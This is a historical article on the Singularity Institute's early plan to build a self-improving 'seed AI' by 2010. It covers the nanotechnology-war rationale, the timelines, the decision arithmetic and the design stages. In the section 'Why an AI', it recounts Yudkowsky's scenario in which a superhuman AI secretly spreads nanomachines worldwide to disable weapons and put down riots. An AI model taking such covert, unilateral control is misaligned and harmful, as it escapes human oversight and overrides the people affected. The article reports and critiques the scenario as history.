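# The Singularity Institute's early plan to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and why it was given up

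## Who founded the Singularity Institute, and what it set out to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit, in Georgia in July 2000. They meant to build an artificial intelligence that would improve its own design until it was more intelligent than any human, and Yudkowsky had already named 2010 as the year by which the work ought to be finished. The Institute never produced such a system. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its leaders now oppose building anything of the kind. In a March 2023 article, Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs; the main passages appear in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology that Issa Rice began.

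### Singularity, seed AI and recursive self-improvement

By "Singularity" the founders meant "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence", as Yudkowsky (2000) defined it in *The Plan to Singularity*. He added a more demanding version for the people working towards it, whose goal was at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe and decide what should happen next.

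The Institute expected so much from a single mind because of an argument by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The Institute held to this argument throughout its time under its first name. Michael Vassar, then its president, summarized it in his letter opening the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011).

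Good started from a machine that already outdid people at everything. Yudkowsky thought the process could start with a program that was well below human ability in general but good enough at working on itself. He called such a program a "seed AI". In *Re: seed AI*, a post to the Extropian mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of future technology, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term and defined a seed AI as one that "understands its own source code, and is capable of rewriting that source code". He was replying to another subscriber, Rob Harris, who had seen the phrase on a philosophy list some eight months earlier and had taken it for a fashionable name for artificial life. Yudkowsky answered that he had published the term before then, but allowed that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with a different meaning.

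Harris also asked a better question, which was how anyone was going to make a program "understand". Programmers have long been able to write code that alters itself, but the definition requires a program that knows what each of its parts is for and can therefore tell which alterations would help. Yudkowsky replied by pointing Harris to a section of his own design notes on how an AI would represent, notice, understand and invent things.

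Recursive self-improvement is what a seed AI is supposed to do once it runs. Suppose an AI rewrites its memory search routine so that searches take half the time. That is an ordinary improvement, and it could easily be the last. The process becomes recursive if the faster search also makes the AI better at finding further rewrites, so that each round of changes raises its skill at the next. Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that the AI would redesign itself to increase its intelligence, then use the increased intelligence to redesign itself again, until it passed the human level. But the gains might shrink from one round to the next and the process might stall. In 2000, whether this would happen was a matter of conjecture.

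Many people used the word "Singularity" more broadly, and still do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied it to the pace of technology as a whole, which he expected to quicken until it amounted to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The quotation is from a notice about his new website, which appeared in early 2001 on the same news page as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The two meanings lead to different kinds of organisation, because a group can try to build a particular machine but can only forecast or prepare for a general acceleration of technology, which no single group brings about.

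### The founders and their circle

Yudkowsky turned twenty in September 1999, ten months before the Institute was founded. The encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes him as "mostly self-educated". At seventeen he had written an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", and in 1998 he released the first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for the kind of program he had in mind.

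He worked most of this out in public among the Extropians, a loose movement whose members believed that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Two graduate students with no money had started the movement's organisation, the Extropy Institute, one of them recalls in the Roots of Progress newsletter. Its email list ran from the early 1990s, and the subscribers included Robin Hanson, who became a well-known economist, and Hal Finney, who later became an early figure in Bitcoin.

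The Singularity was a regular subject on the list. In September 1998 members spent two weeks debating the ideas of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who had done most to popularise the term, and Vinge took part. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) opens with a post by Finney on whether human beings could understand their successors at all. It includes two posts by Yudkowsky, both from the week after his nineteenth birthday, and four by Hanson, who was still arguing with him about the Singularity ten years later.

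In March 1999, Yudkowsky launched a separate mailing list for "Singularitarians". *LIST: Singularitarians*, the announcement, described them as people who intended to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Membership was restricted, and the list was for discussing specific efforts and immediate choices. Its rules excluded futuristic speculation and general debate about the Singularity. Six months later, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians how their institute and the Foresight Institute had begun, including who founded them, where the early money came from, when they incorporated and what their charters looked like. He said he supposed readers could guess why he was asking, and told them not to take the question as a promise. Within three weeks he had told the Singularitarian list about a document called "Creating the Singularity", which he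 published on 1 January 2000 as *The Plan to Singularity*.

The Foresight Institute, the other model he asked about, was a Californian organisation concerned with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Yudkowsky was one of its Senior Associates, and its meetings gave him an audience outside the mailing lists. He rushed out the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in time for a Foresight gathering in May 2000, and the following spring's gathering had a special interest group on the Singularity. His main reason for haste was his fear of nanotechnological war.

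Brian Atkins was on the same mailing list. He and Yudkowsky met there after both had subscribed for several years, according to a 2005 version of the Wikipedia article on the Institute, a copy of which survives on a blog as *Yudkowsky* (2005). The Institute described Brian and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) as internet entrepreneurs, and they provided its initial funding. Later accounts differ on who founded it. Some name only Yudkowsky as founder and describe the Atkinses as his funders, while the 2005 article leaves out Sabine Atkins. The Institute named all three as founders on its early website and in its 2011 strategic plan.

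### The founding and the stated purpose

Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 described a "Singularity Institute" that would provide the administrative support for a much larger project. Volunteers around the world would write the core software as open source, and businesses would build an industry on top of it. The Institute would pay for the first prototype, provide legal and web services, and fund the final push to a seed AI. Yudkowsky expected the Institute to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. Private foundations would fund it at first, and Silicon Valley millionaires later. He did not count on small donors, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80 per cent of their money from a few large ones.

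The organisation the founders set up was leaner than that. By September 2000 Yudkowsky, the Institute's chief theorist, had marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. In a note at the head of the document, he explained that the Institute did not, for the time being, intend to use open-source methods, and that an AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He now understood seed AI better, he said, and a small group might be able to build one with fewer resources than he had supposed. He was becoming more optimistic about the difficulty of the task as the Institute was starting out, but he kept the older strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

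Sources disagree about the day the Institute was founded. Its "About" page, which Timelines quotes, gives 27 July 2000 as the date the three founders incorporated it under Georgia's nonprofit corporation law. The 2005 article *Yudkowsky* gives 22 July and places the founding in Atlanta. The Institute's tax return for that year gives only the month. The 27th is the safer date because it comes from the Institute itself and refers to its legal incorporation.

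The tax return also gives the Institute's official purpose. The form, which American charities file each year with the Internal Revenue Service, asks for the organisation's "primary exempt purpose", the activity that earns it relief from tax. The Institute answered, "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It kept this wording until 2006 and replaced it in 2007. "Friendly" with a capital letter was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as the AI changes. Charities file the form after the end of the year it covers, so the wording is good evidence of what the Institute told the government from 2001 onwards, and somewhat weaker evidence of how the founders would have described their purpose in July 2000.

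Natasha Vita-More, a prominent Extropian, had asked whether the new body meant to research the coming Singularity and find ways of coping with it, or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky's reply is quoted in a message Atkins sent to the Extropian list that summer, *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...* (Atkins, 2000). "Neither," he wrote. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He said that he and his colleagues had refined their analysis until this course was "known to be significantly more promising" than any other, and that time was valuable. Atkins, who signed as the Institute's director, added that a futurist named John Smart was looking after the remaining work, with a website for studying the Singularity, spreading the idea and eventually holding conferences. Atkins evidently saw this as separate from the Institute's job.

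On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, announced that the Institute had become a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which allowed American donors to deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In a longer notice to the Foresight Institute, he wrote that the Singularity Institute was analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and had begun promoting Friendly AI to other AI projects. Its "long-term purpose" was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond the human level. This aim had not changed since September, but the Institute now described building the AI as a future task and had added persuading other developers to its current work.

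The organisation behind this programme was very small and funded entirely by individual donors. According to the 2005 article, Tyler Emerson, hired as executive director in March 2004, was only its second full-time employee. That count presumably covers only paid staff, since the same article describes a volunteer coordinator in 2002 as full-time.

### Documents and events, 1998 to 2013

The dates below come from Timelines, except the date of *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which comes from the 2005 article. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* dates the name change to February 2013, while the list gives the day it was announced.

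- 1998: Yudkowsky publishes the first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*.
- 11 March 1999: Yudkowsky launches the Singularitarian mailing list.
- 1 January 2000: Yudkowsky publishes *The Plan to Singularity*.
- 18 May 2000: Yudkowsky releases version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI*.
- 27 July 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses incorporate the Institute.
- 8 April 2001: The Institute announces its tax-exempt status.
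- 18 May 2001: The Institute releases *General Intelligence and Seed AI*.
- 15 June 2001: Yudkowsky publishes version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*.
- 23 July 2001: The Institute launches the Flare programming language project.
- 7 April 2002: Yudkowsky announces a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.
- 2003: The Institute officially cancels Flare.
- May 2004: Yudkowsky writes *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, at first under the title *Collective Volition*.
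- February 2005: The Institute moves from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area.
- 13 May 2006: The first Singularity Summit, a public conference, takes place at Stanford University.
- 2007: The Institute changes its mission statement.
- November and December 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.
- February 2009: Yudkowsky starts the website LessWrong.
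- 29 October 2010: Ben Goertzel, the Institute's former director of research, publishes "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".
- 11 May 2012: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute".
- 30 January 2013: The Institute announces its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

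## The case for building a self-improving AI by 2010

*The Plan to Singularity* described a race between nanotechnology and AI. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to give armies weapons that could kill everyone, and he expected this to happen before AI arrived unless someone sped up its development. In *SITE*, the message that announced the plan to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (2000) gave 2010 as the target date, assuming work would start soon.

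The strongest version of the argument is that powerful organisations will develop nanotechnology for war, that nobody can stop them, and that the war may destroy humanity. A mind smarter than any human could prevent this, and of the several ways to produce one, AI is the one that extra effort would speed up most. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should therefore try to finish AI before nanotechnology arrives. The argument requires only that the attempt improve the odds, even if AI is unlikely to come first or to be finished by 2010.

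### Nanotechnology as the threat

Yudkowsky had in mind the kind of nanotechnology that the engineer Eric Drexler had described in the 1980s, in which machines the size of molecules would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. People who took the idea seriously worried about two disasters. One was an accident, nicknamed "grey goo", in which self-copying machines escape and consume whatever they can use. The other was a war fought with nanotechnological weapons, which Yudkowsky called "nanowar" and thought was much more likely and deadlier.

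Yudkowsky had argued on the Extropian list in January 1999 that nanotechnological weapons would be worse than nuclear ones. He claimed that they were far more destructive, that a country could develop them with less warning to its rivals, that they favoured whoever struck first, and that their users stood to gain more. Each of these differences would weaken deterrence. In the Cold War, both sides knew that enough missiles would survive an attack to destroy the attacker. A country with nanoweapons might hope to disarm its enemy in one blow, and an enemy that saw this coming might launch its nuclear missiles first. He concluded, "So the world will blow up."

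Yudkowsky later listed Mark Gubrud's paper "Nanotechnology and International Security" among the arguments that had convinced him. The text in the Foresight Institute's archives describes a similar instability. If two roughly equal powers could automate their arms production, each would feel pressure to begin a full-scale build-up before the other did. Once their forces stood close together at sea and in space, the first to strike would have the advantage, and older weapons, including nuclear ones, would become vulnerable to new kinds of attack. In Gubrud's scenario, though, "advanced artificial intelligence" automates the factories. If the worst arms race needs advanced AI, then Yudkowsky's plan to spread AI through industry as fast as possible might bring that race closer.

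Another subscriber objected to Yudkowsky's 1999 message, arguing that nuclear war could not end civilisation. Even at the height of the Cold War, he wrote, nobody had built enough high-yield weapons to do it. A war with the arsenals of the day would kill huge numbers of people and push industry back to its state before the Second World War for a couple of decades, but the survivors would still reach a Singularity. Yudkowsky called this reassuring, and a year later he wrote in his plan that a nuclear war would probably not wipe out humanity and would set it back by ten to fifty years. That would only delay the danger, because humanity would then face "pretty much the same situation" again.

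Yudkowsky had made a more general version of this reply in a 1999 essay. He argued that civilisation has only two stable end states, superintelligence and extinction, and must eventually settle in one of them, however many wars and recoveries come first. His best guess was that this generation would see which. Ben Garfinkel reprints a long passage from the essay in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), where he warns readers against relying too heavily on Yudkowsky's judgement and openly selects Yudkowsky's worst predictions.

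The weakest part of the premise is the predicted war. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture how events would unfold. He could find no account of the stages of nanotechnology's development, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take to write. He could not predict his own reaction, although he had been thinking about the technology since he was eleven. He still judged that most people on Earth would probably become casualties and that there was a significant chance of extinction. That is enough for the argument, which needs only a substantial risk, but it is much less than the certainty he had claimed on the mailing list.

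### The no-intervention dates

To work out how much of a hurry humanity was in, Yudkowsky used what he called "CRNS time", short for "Current Rate No Singularity". This is the year in which a technology would arrive if progress went on at its current pace and nobody intervened. Each date also assumes that none of the other technologies has come first. The date for AI, for instance, ignores the help that researchers would get from computers built with nanotechnology. These were the estimates that Yudkowsky gave:

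| Technology | No-intervention date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults whose brains have been altered to make them more rational | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Devices that join a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People altered in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

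Yudkowsky based his nanotechnology estimate on Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* magazine had quoted in 1995. He combined it with other experts' guesses and later news to produce a probability curve. He gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and an even chance of arriving by 2012. Reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments then led him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier.

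An AI that arrived on its own schedule, in 2020, would come ten years after that midpoint. By then, even on the slower curve, nanotechnology had at least a 95 per cent chance of already existing. The target of 2010 was therefore a deadline, set about a decade earlier than Yudkowsky's own forecast for AI, and he said in the plan's opening pages that it was "not the most likely date". If nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, an AI finished that year would have only about an even chance of being in time, which helps to explain why he preferred 2005. He allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly, but did not want to count on it.

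As evidence for the 2010 date, Yudkowsky's 1999 essay had cited machines that could make any chosen DNA sequence, and probes that could place single atoms and had recently formed chemical bonds. He also recalled a graph of the smallest objects that engineers could manipulate, which reached the atomic scale in about 2035 when extended forward. He set it aside because it predated the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move individual atoms and which IBM researchers had used to spell out the company's name. His own guess was "no later than 2010". But moving atoms one at a time in a laboratory is a long way from building machines that build other machines, and the case for hurry depended on how long that step would take. If the graph was right, AI would have arrived fifteen years before nanotechnology without any help. No country had Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in 2010, and none has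 it today.

### Could anyone stop or delay it?

One of Yudkowsky's rules for thinking about the future was that in any large group of people, at least one will do the thing you fear. Nanotechnology equipment was also cheap. He thought the Institute itself might keep a small nanotechnology laboratory in its basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins, and that this would be easier to obtain than a supercomputer.

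His preparations for a ban on AI research support the same conclusion. He proposed keeping copies of the project's materials in several countries and being ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If governments everywhere opposed the work, volunteers could work in secret and submit encrypted code anonymously. A group determined to build nanoweapons could presumably use the same methods.

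This is a good argument that no ban on nanotechnology would last forever, but a weaker one that nobody could delay it. By Yudkowsky's own dates, a ten-year delay to nanotechnology would have closed the gap as well as a ten-year gain for AI. He distrusted political solutions on principle. He quoted a maxim he called "Clemmensen's Law", which held that the existing system was good enough to reach the Singularity, that moderate changes to it would hardly affect the date, and that radical changes would probably cause enough upheaval to delay it. His reading was "Don't meddle." But the maxim also counts against his own project. If moderate changes hardly affect the date, a small nonprofit could bring it forward by ten years only if AI was unusually easy to speed up.

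### Why an AI

The plan depended on the AI being able to stop a war, and Yudkowsky described how it might do so. Once the seed AI had passed the human level, it would use the laboratory in the basement to develop full nanotechnology, which he expected to take a couple of days. Microscopic machines would then spread quietly around the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and put down riots. The Institute's success would stay secret until then. Yudkowsky added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and "could be totally off base".

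The plan depends on the AI being able to do in days what Drexler expected to take human engineers another fifteen years. It also depends on the AI wanting to protect people, a problem the Institute later put ahead of building anything. But an AI with these abilities and that intention would remove the danger and others too, which made superintelligence a more attractive goal than a better treaty or weapon.

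Of the other ways to get a smarter mind, Yudkowsky thought uploading was hopeless as a competitor because it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and hard to speed up. Using nanotechnology to improve living brains would require machines that could work safely inside the body. These are harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would come first.

His table put adults with altered brains in 2015, five years before AI, so timing alone favoured them. But he expected these people, whom he called "Zetetics", to be more rational than others but not vastly more intelligent. He hoped they would be hard to corrupt and that a desperate government might hand them control of nanotechnology, though he rated this "a fringe probability". They could not take control of events by their own abilities, as he expected the AI to do.

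So the case for AI rested on the claim that it was "relatively easy to accelerate". The claim has some merit, since software needs no factories, surgery or clinical trials, and anyone with a computer can work on it. Yet Yudkowsky also called the creation of a mind the "hardest solvable intellectual task in existence" and said it would take more genius than any single breakthrough in history. He wrote that fundamental breakthroughs are hard to produce by hard work alone. Money can hire programmers more easily than it can buy progress in brain surgery, but by his own account the project lacked more than programmers. He thought his ideas would be enough to supply the rest, though he expected to laugh at them in five years.

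### Choosing between actions

Yudkowsky called his method "navigation". In his view, futurists merely predicted a future, while a navigator compared how different actions would change the probabilities of many futures. In the plan's example, action A1 leads to nanowar with a probability of 30 per cent and to a Singularity with a probability of 50 per cent. For action A2, the probabilities are 20 and 45 per cent. To find an action's value, one multiplies each outcome's probability by its value and adds up the results.

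He did not go on to do the sum for these two actions, so the figures that follow are not his. Let the Singularity be worth 1, let nanowar be worth −n, and let every other outcome be worth 0. Then:

- A1 is worth 0.5 − 0.3n.
- A2 is worth 0.45 − 0.2n.

A2 is better when 0.1n is greater than 0.05, so when n is greater than 0.5. Someone who thinks nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good should choose A2, even though it makes the Singularity less likely. If nanowar is as bad as the Singularity is good, A1 scores 0.2 and A2 scores 0.25. For Yudkowsky, n was surely well above 0.5, since his first rule of navigation was to avoid losing permanently.

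Valuing all other outcomes at zero does not quite fit his views, however. A1 leaves a 20 per cent chance that neither the Singularity nor nanowar happens, and A2 a 35 per cent chance, but he believed that civilisation must eventually end up in one state or the other. If it continues until one of them happens, and their relative odds stay the same, A1 leads to the Singularity in 50 cases out of 80, or 62.5 per cent, and A2 in 45 out of 65, or about 69 per cent. On these assumptions, A2 is the better choice for anyone who prefers the Singularity to nanowar, however bad they think nanowar is.

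Yudkowsky used this reasoning to settle disputes among supporters of the Singularity. Some of them wanted the first superhuman mind to be an uploaded person, because they thought a former human would be kinder than a machine. He argued that even if they were right, they should not sabotage AI projects, because the infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. He did not think humanity could "afford to be picky, at all" about which kind it got.

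He never did the arithmetic himself when making decisions. He thought it was enough to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten, and that a person should use some other method if small changes in the assumptions altered the advice. The advice to hurry AI stays the same if the nanotechnology date moves by a few years, since nanotechnology would still arrive first unless AI had help. It changes if the date moves from 2010 to 2035. The main risk to the plan was therefore that he had the wrong picture of how nanotechnology would develop, rather than that he had made small errors.

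### An industry to carry the work

The plan had to bring AI forward by ten years, and Yudkowsky did not think a private team could do it. He wrote that a team that tried to "go it alone" would use up all its resources on a few simple algorithms and the rudiments of its tools. He wanted AI to grow in "Internet time", as fast as the World Wide Web. The Web had grown because a few people designed its basic protocols while millions of others supplied the content, and he wanted to divide the work on AI in the same way. The open-source core, whose code anyone could read, use and change, would serve as the protocols. Businesses would supply the content by writing domain modules, each equipping the AI to handle one kind of subject matter, such as a company's cash flow.

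Companies would do this because it would be profitable. Earlier AI firms had promised to replace human experts and had mostly disappointed their investors. Yudkowsky wanted to sell a more mundane tool that helped programmers write and repair software. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would be worth a great deal. An AI that works on source code is also closer to one that can improve itself, so companies trying to cut their own costs would develop the abilities that a seed AI needs, and some of their improvements would flow back to the shared core.

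He thought that change fast enough to produce a seed AI by 2010 might cause mass unemployment, so he wanted to favour uses such as education that would help people adapt. He also expected some of the public to react badly. An early version of the plan had volunteers running the final program on their own computers across the internet. He dropped this largely because he thought it would attract protest and regulation, and proposed renting supercomputers discreetly instead.

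The industry had a serious weakness as a way of gaining ten years, because it depended on the technology it was supposed to bring about. Companies would not write modules for a core that did nothing useful, and Yudkowsky's evidence that a small group could build a useful one was a single earlier program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, whose code was not available. If the core disappointed, the project would lose the volunteers, the profits and the extra speed. Still, the plan would have produced something of value in its early stages even if the seed AI never came, as Yudkowsky had designed it to.

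### The schedule and the budget

Yudkowsky warned at the start of his schedule that all the times were "wild guesses" that could stretch indefinitely and were less likely to shrink. He hoped to release the first version of a new programming language, Flare, within six months to a year. While others worked on Flare, he would design the core AI, which would take him another six months to a year if he also had duties at the Institute. After two or three years, the AI would do something impressive enough to attract volunteers, and after a further year of work it would be ready for business.

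On this basis, Yudkowsky did not expect many users for at least four years, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". He reasoned that if an AI gold rush could begin in four years, "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in ...".

He gave no estimate for any part of that work. The plan's technological timeline has fourteen steps, and he estimated times only for the first two, the early version of Flare and the first core AI. The other twelve include the seed AI itself. He thought scheduling them would be "pointless and unrealistic" because he would have to revise the schedule completely anyway. That is a sensible attitude to research, but it means that he got the six years from the deadline, by subtracting the four years he could roughly account for from the decade.

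The budget also covered only the beginning. Yudkowsky thought the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 in all to be sure of surviving for three years. That would pay for one developer to work on Flare and for Yudkowsky to work on the core AI. With no money, he could call on perhaps three part-time volunteers. With about $30,000, he could start work and hope that grants followed. He said that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity. Renting a supercomputer for the final run might cost a couple of million dollars for a few days.

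The announcement's longest section, according to its table of contents, covers what to do if nanotechnology comes first. Yudkowsky suggested designing space stations in advance, so that some people could survive a war on Earth, and preparing a crude seed AI that could run as soon as anybody used nanotechnology to build a computer. In that section he wrote that the deadline increasingly looked more like 2005 than 2020, and called the chance of meeting it "damned tenuous". He thought that if any intelligent life survived, somebody would eventually build an AI, so losing the race would not necessarily end the project, though it would kill a very large number of people and might destroy everything.

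### The plan after July 2000

The Institute kept the goal and the date but dropped the industry from its plan, leaving the whole task to its private research team. Yudkowsky was confident in such a small group because of the design in the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He was still revising that design when the Institute opened, and Timelines dates version 2.2.0 to 7 September 2000.

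In January, Yudkowsky had written that a true mind was "too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He had hoped the industry would solve that problem and also let him beat his forecast by ten years. The new strategy had neither the outside programmers nor the companies' money. It depended on the new design being so much better that a few people could do what he had recently thought would take thousands. Nobody had built the design yet, so the evidence for this was limited to the design itself.

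By 2001 the Institute expected its "final-stage AI" to pass the human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", according to a passage quoted in Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. It described this as only a guess that depended heavily on funding. The earlier plan had treated 2010 as the deadline for building AI and 2020 as the date it would arrive if nobody intervened. In the new estimate, 2010 was among the dates the Institute thought most likely, and 2020 was the latest in the range.

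Yudkowsky still sometimes distinguished between predicting a date for the Singularity and aiming for one. In the 2001 version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity", he wrote that he had a target date but did not project one. He would have liked it to be 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of managing this if someone gave him $100 million a year, a thousand times what he had asked for to get started. He said the Institute would like to finish in about 2008.

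In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message sent to the SL4 mailing list in August 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that progress on Flare should not be confused with progress on the AI. The first milestone for the seed AI was to get its parts to work in isolation. The second was to get them to work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, with the programmers arranging every step beforehand. If the Institute was to finish in 2008, it had about seven years to get from there to a machine that could redesign itself.

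## How the self-improving AI was meant to work

Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI began in 1998, when Max More, a leading Extropian, challenged his claim that an AI with human intelligence would lead to one with far more. In reply, Yudkowsky tried to write down every principle that would affect such an AI's progress, and he realised that his notes deserved a page of their own. That September he announced a draft of *Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which was about half finished and already 210 kilobytes long. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where a Power is a mind far beyond the human level.

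Yudkowsky rewrote the design several times over the next four years. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) introduced the second version with the sentence "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in May 2001. The fullest academic statement of the design was *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), written for a book that Ben Goertzel was co-editing. The vocabulary changed, but Yudkowsky still held that intelligence has no single secret, and that a mind needs many specialised parts that somebody has to design to work together.

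### Domain modules

In the early design, most of the AI's parts were domain modules, or "domdules", the kind that companies were to write for their own subject matter. Yudkowsky said each module had to let the AI represent, notice, understand and invent things in the module's field.

Yudkowsky cared most about the module for source code. He called it a "codic cortex", after the visual cortex, the part of the brain that picks out edges and shapes in what we see. People have no such organ for code, so they read a program line by line and work out what it does. Yudkowsky compared this to a blind painter filling in a picture one pixel at a time.

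Suppose a bank's program takes an account number, looks up the customer's record and prints the balance. The lookup returns a pointer, the address of the record in the computer's memory. If the account does not exist, the lookup returns a null pointer, which points to no record. The next line follows the pointer without checking it, so a mistyped number crashes the program. The bank program is invented, but Yudkowsky (2000) used the unchecked pointer as an example in *What is a codic cortex?*

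To represent the program, the module needs data structures that mirror the lookup, the pointer, the line that follows the pointer, and the order of execution. A text file of the program is not enough, because it doesn't connect the pointer on one line with its use on the next.

Small routines called "codelets" detect simple facts and attach them to those structures. One codelet records that the lookup can return a null pointer, and another that no check comes before the line that uses it. Yudkowsky saw the missing check as a feature of the code, just as an edge is a feature of an image. He suggested that the module might run each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to work out what the line did. Most random account numbers would belong to nobody, so these tests would soon trigger the crash.

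At this point the AI has perceived the missing check but has not judged whether it matters. To understand it, the AI has to connect it to the program's purpose. The program exists to give people their balances, clerks mistype numbers, and a crash stops the work. In a different program, an earlier step might already have rejected unknown numbers, and the missing check would do no harm. The source-code module cannot settle this alone, so it relies on "architectural" modules, which handle causes, goals and similarities in any subject.

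Inventing means starting from a goal and producing a design that meets it. If the goal is a program that doesn't crash when given a wrong number, the AI could add a check and an error message, or rewrite the lookup so that it never returns a null pointer. It could then use its codelets on the new version to see whether the fault was gone.

Yudkowsky accepted that some conventional software already had features in common with a codic cortex. One example was an optimising compiler, which translates a program into fast instructions for the machine. The new part was the general machinery for understanding and inventing, which every module would share. A company could write a module that described its cash flow, and the rest of the AI would supply the planning, prediction and design. An AI that knew how to look for anomalies in one field could learn to look for them in another after a little experience.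 Yudkowsky left it to the industry to find out how much ability people would gain by combining modules, and how much work that would take.

By May 2000 Yudkowsky had moved most of the thinking out of the module he called a codic cortex. He explained that it "doesn't write code". It sees code, and a larger system forms concepts about what it sees and then designs something. He contrasted this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. As he understood it, Deep Blue examined individual boards but would not notice a pattern that recurred across them. He warned that programmers who wrote the higher layers directly as code would not get flexible ones. The warning applied to his own plan, published less than five months earlier, in which the first AI's higher layers were to be written that way.

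### The planned stages

Yudkowsky worked out the stages backwards from the finished seed AI, asking what would have to exist before each one, until he got down to Flare, a programming language that ordinary programmers could write. He said the whole path became clear to him in the early hours of 28 April 1999. Most stages were meant to supply something that a later one would use, but not all were essential. The team could write the first AI in Python, an existing language, if Flare was not ready, and Yudkowsky thought the plan could do without a late stage in which AI took over ordinary programming.

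The first AI was to be Aicore One, or "Chrystalyn". Yudkowsky called it "crystalline" because programmers would write its parts by hand and people could read the meaning of each part directly. It would have modules, a model of the world, goals and some ability to improve its own rules. It would not be able to change its own architecture, learn a new field unaided or fit new modules together by itself. For two modules to cooperate, whoever wrote one might have to know about the other. Even so, he thought it could spot bugs, translate between data formats and move programs from one operating system to another. It would give the next stage a standard framework and people with a reason to write modules for it.

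Aicore Two would come with a "Planetary AI Pool", a central store where copies of the AI around the world would share what they had learned. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a word processor infers that a user who makes regular entries in a document wants each one dated, and other people's word processors download the trick. The pool would also hold modules and general rules of thumb, including those for working on code. The next stage would come from this material. Yudkowsky worried that the pool might yield all its interesting results in the first two days. It would apply a lot of computing power to small adjustments, but no machine in it would be more intelligent than its own hardware allowed.

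Once there were enough modules for code, they could be combined into a "self-optimising compiler", an idea Yudkowsky credited to another Singularitarian, Dan Clemmensen. It would translate programs from any language into Flare, Flare into fast machine code, and machine code back into something readable. Programmers could then write the AI in a convenient language without making it slow. More importantly, the AI could read all of itself, if necessary by examining its own program in memory. The later stages needed both the speed and this access.

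Yudkowsky recognised that making a program faster does not necessarily make it more intelligent. He expected this stage to produce a highly optimised design, perhaps with a few new tricks, but not a new kind of design.

Aicore Three would learn to link its own modules. People might still have to label the functions in each module, but the AI would work out how two sets of labels corresponded by studying which things were similar and which varied together. The separate skills that programmers had built up over the years could then combine, and Yudkowsky expected the system's total intelligence to take "a huge leap". The programmers would also begin to document the AI's code in a form that the AI could understand. Yudkowsky thought all this was necessary for a seed AI but probably not sufficient, because the system would still lack "a fundamental spark of creativity".

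The full seed AI was called Elisson. Its builders would explain every part of the AI to it, from the low-level code to the reasoning in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and would try to reproduce every useful detail of human thought. They would also teach it what "better thinking" meant, so that it could compare designs for a mind and choose between them, and would "add the spark of creativity". The project would begin as soon as AI had a large commercial market, and would draw on Aicore Three for its raw material.

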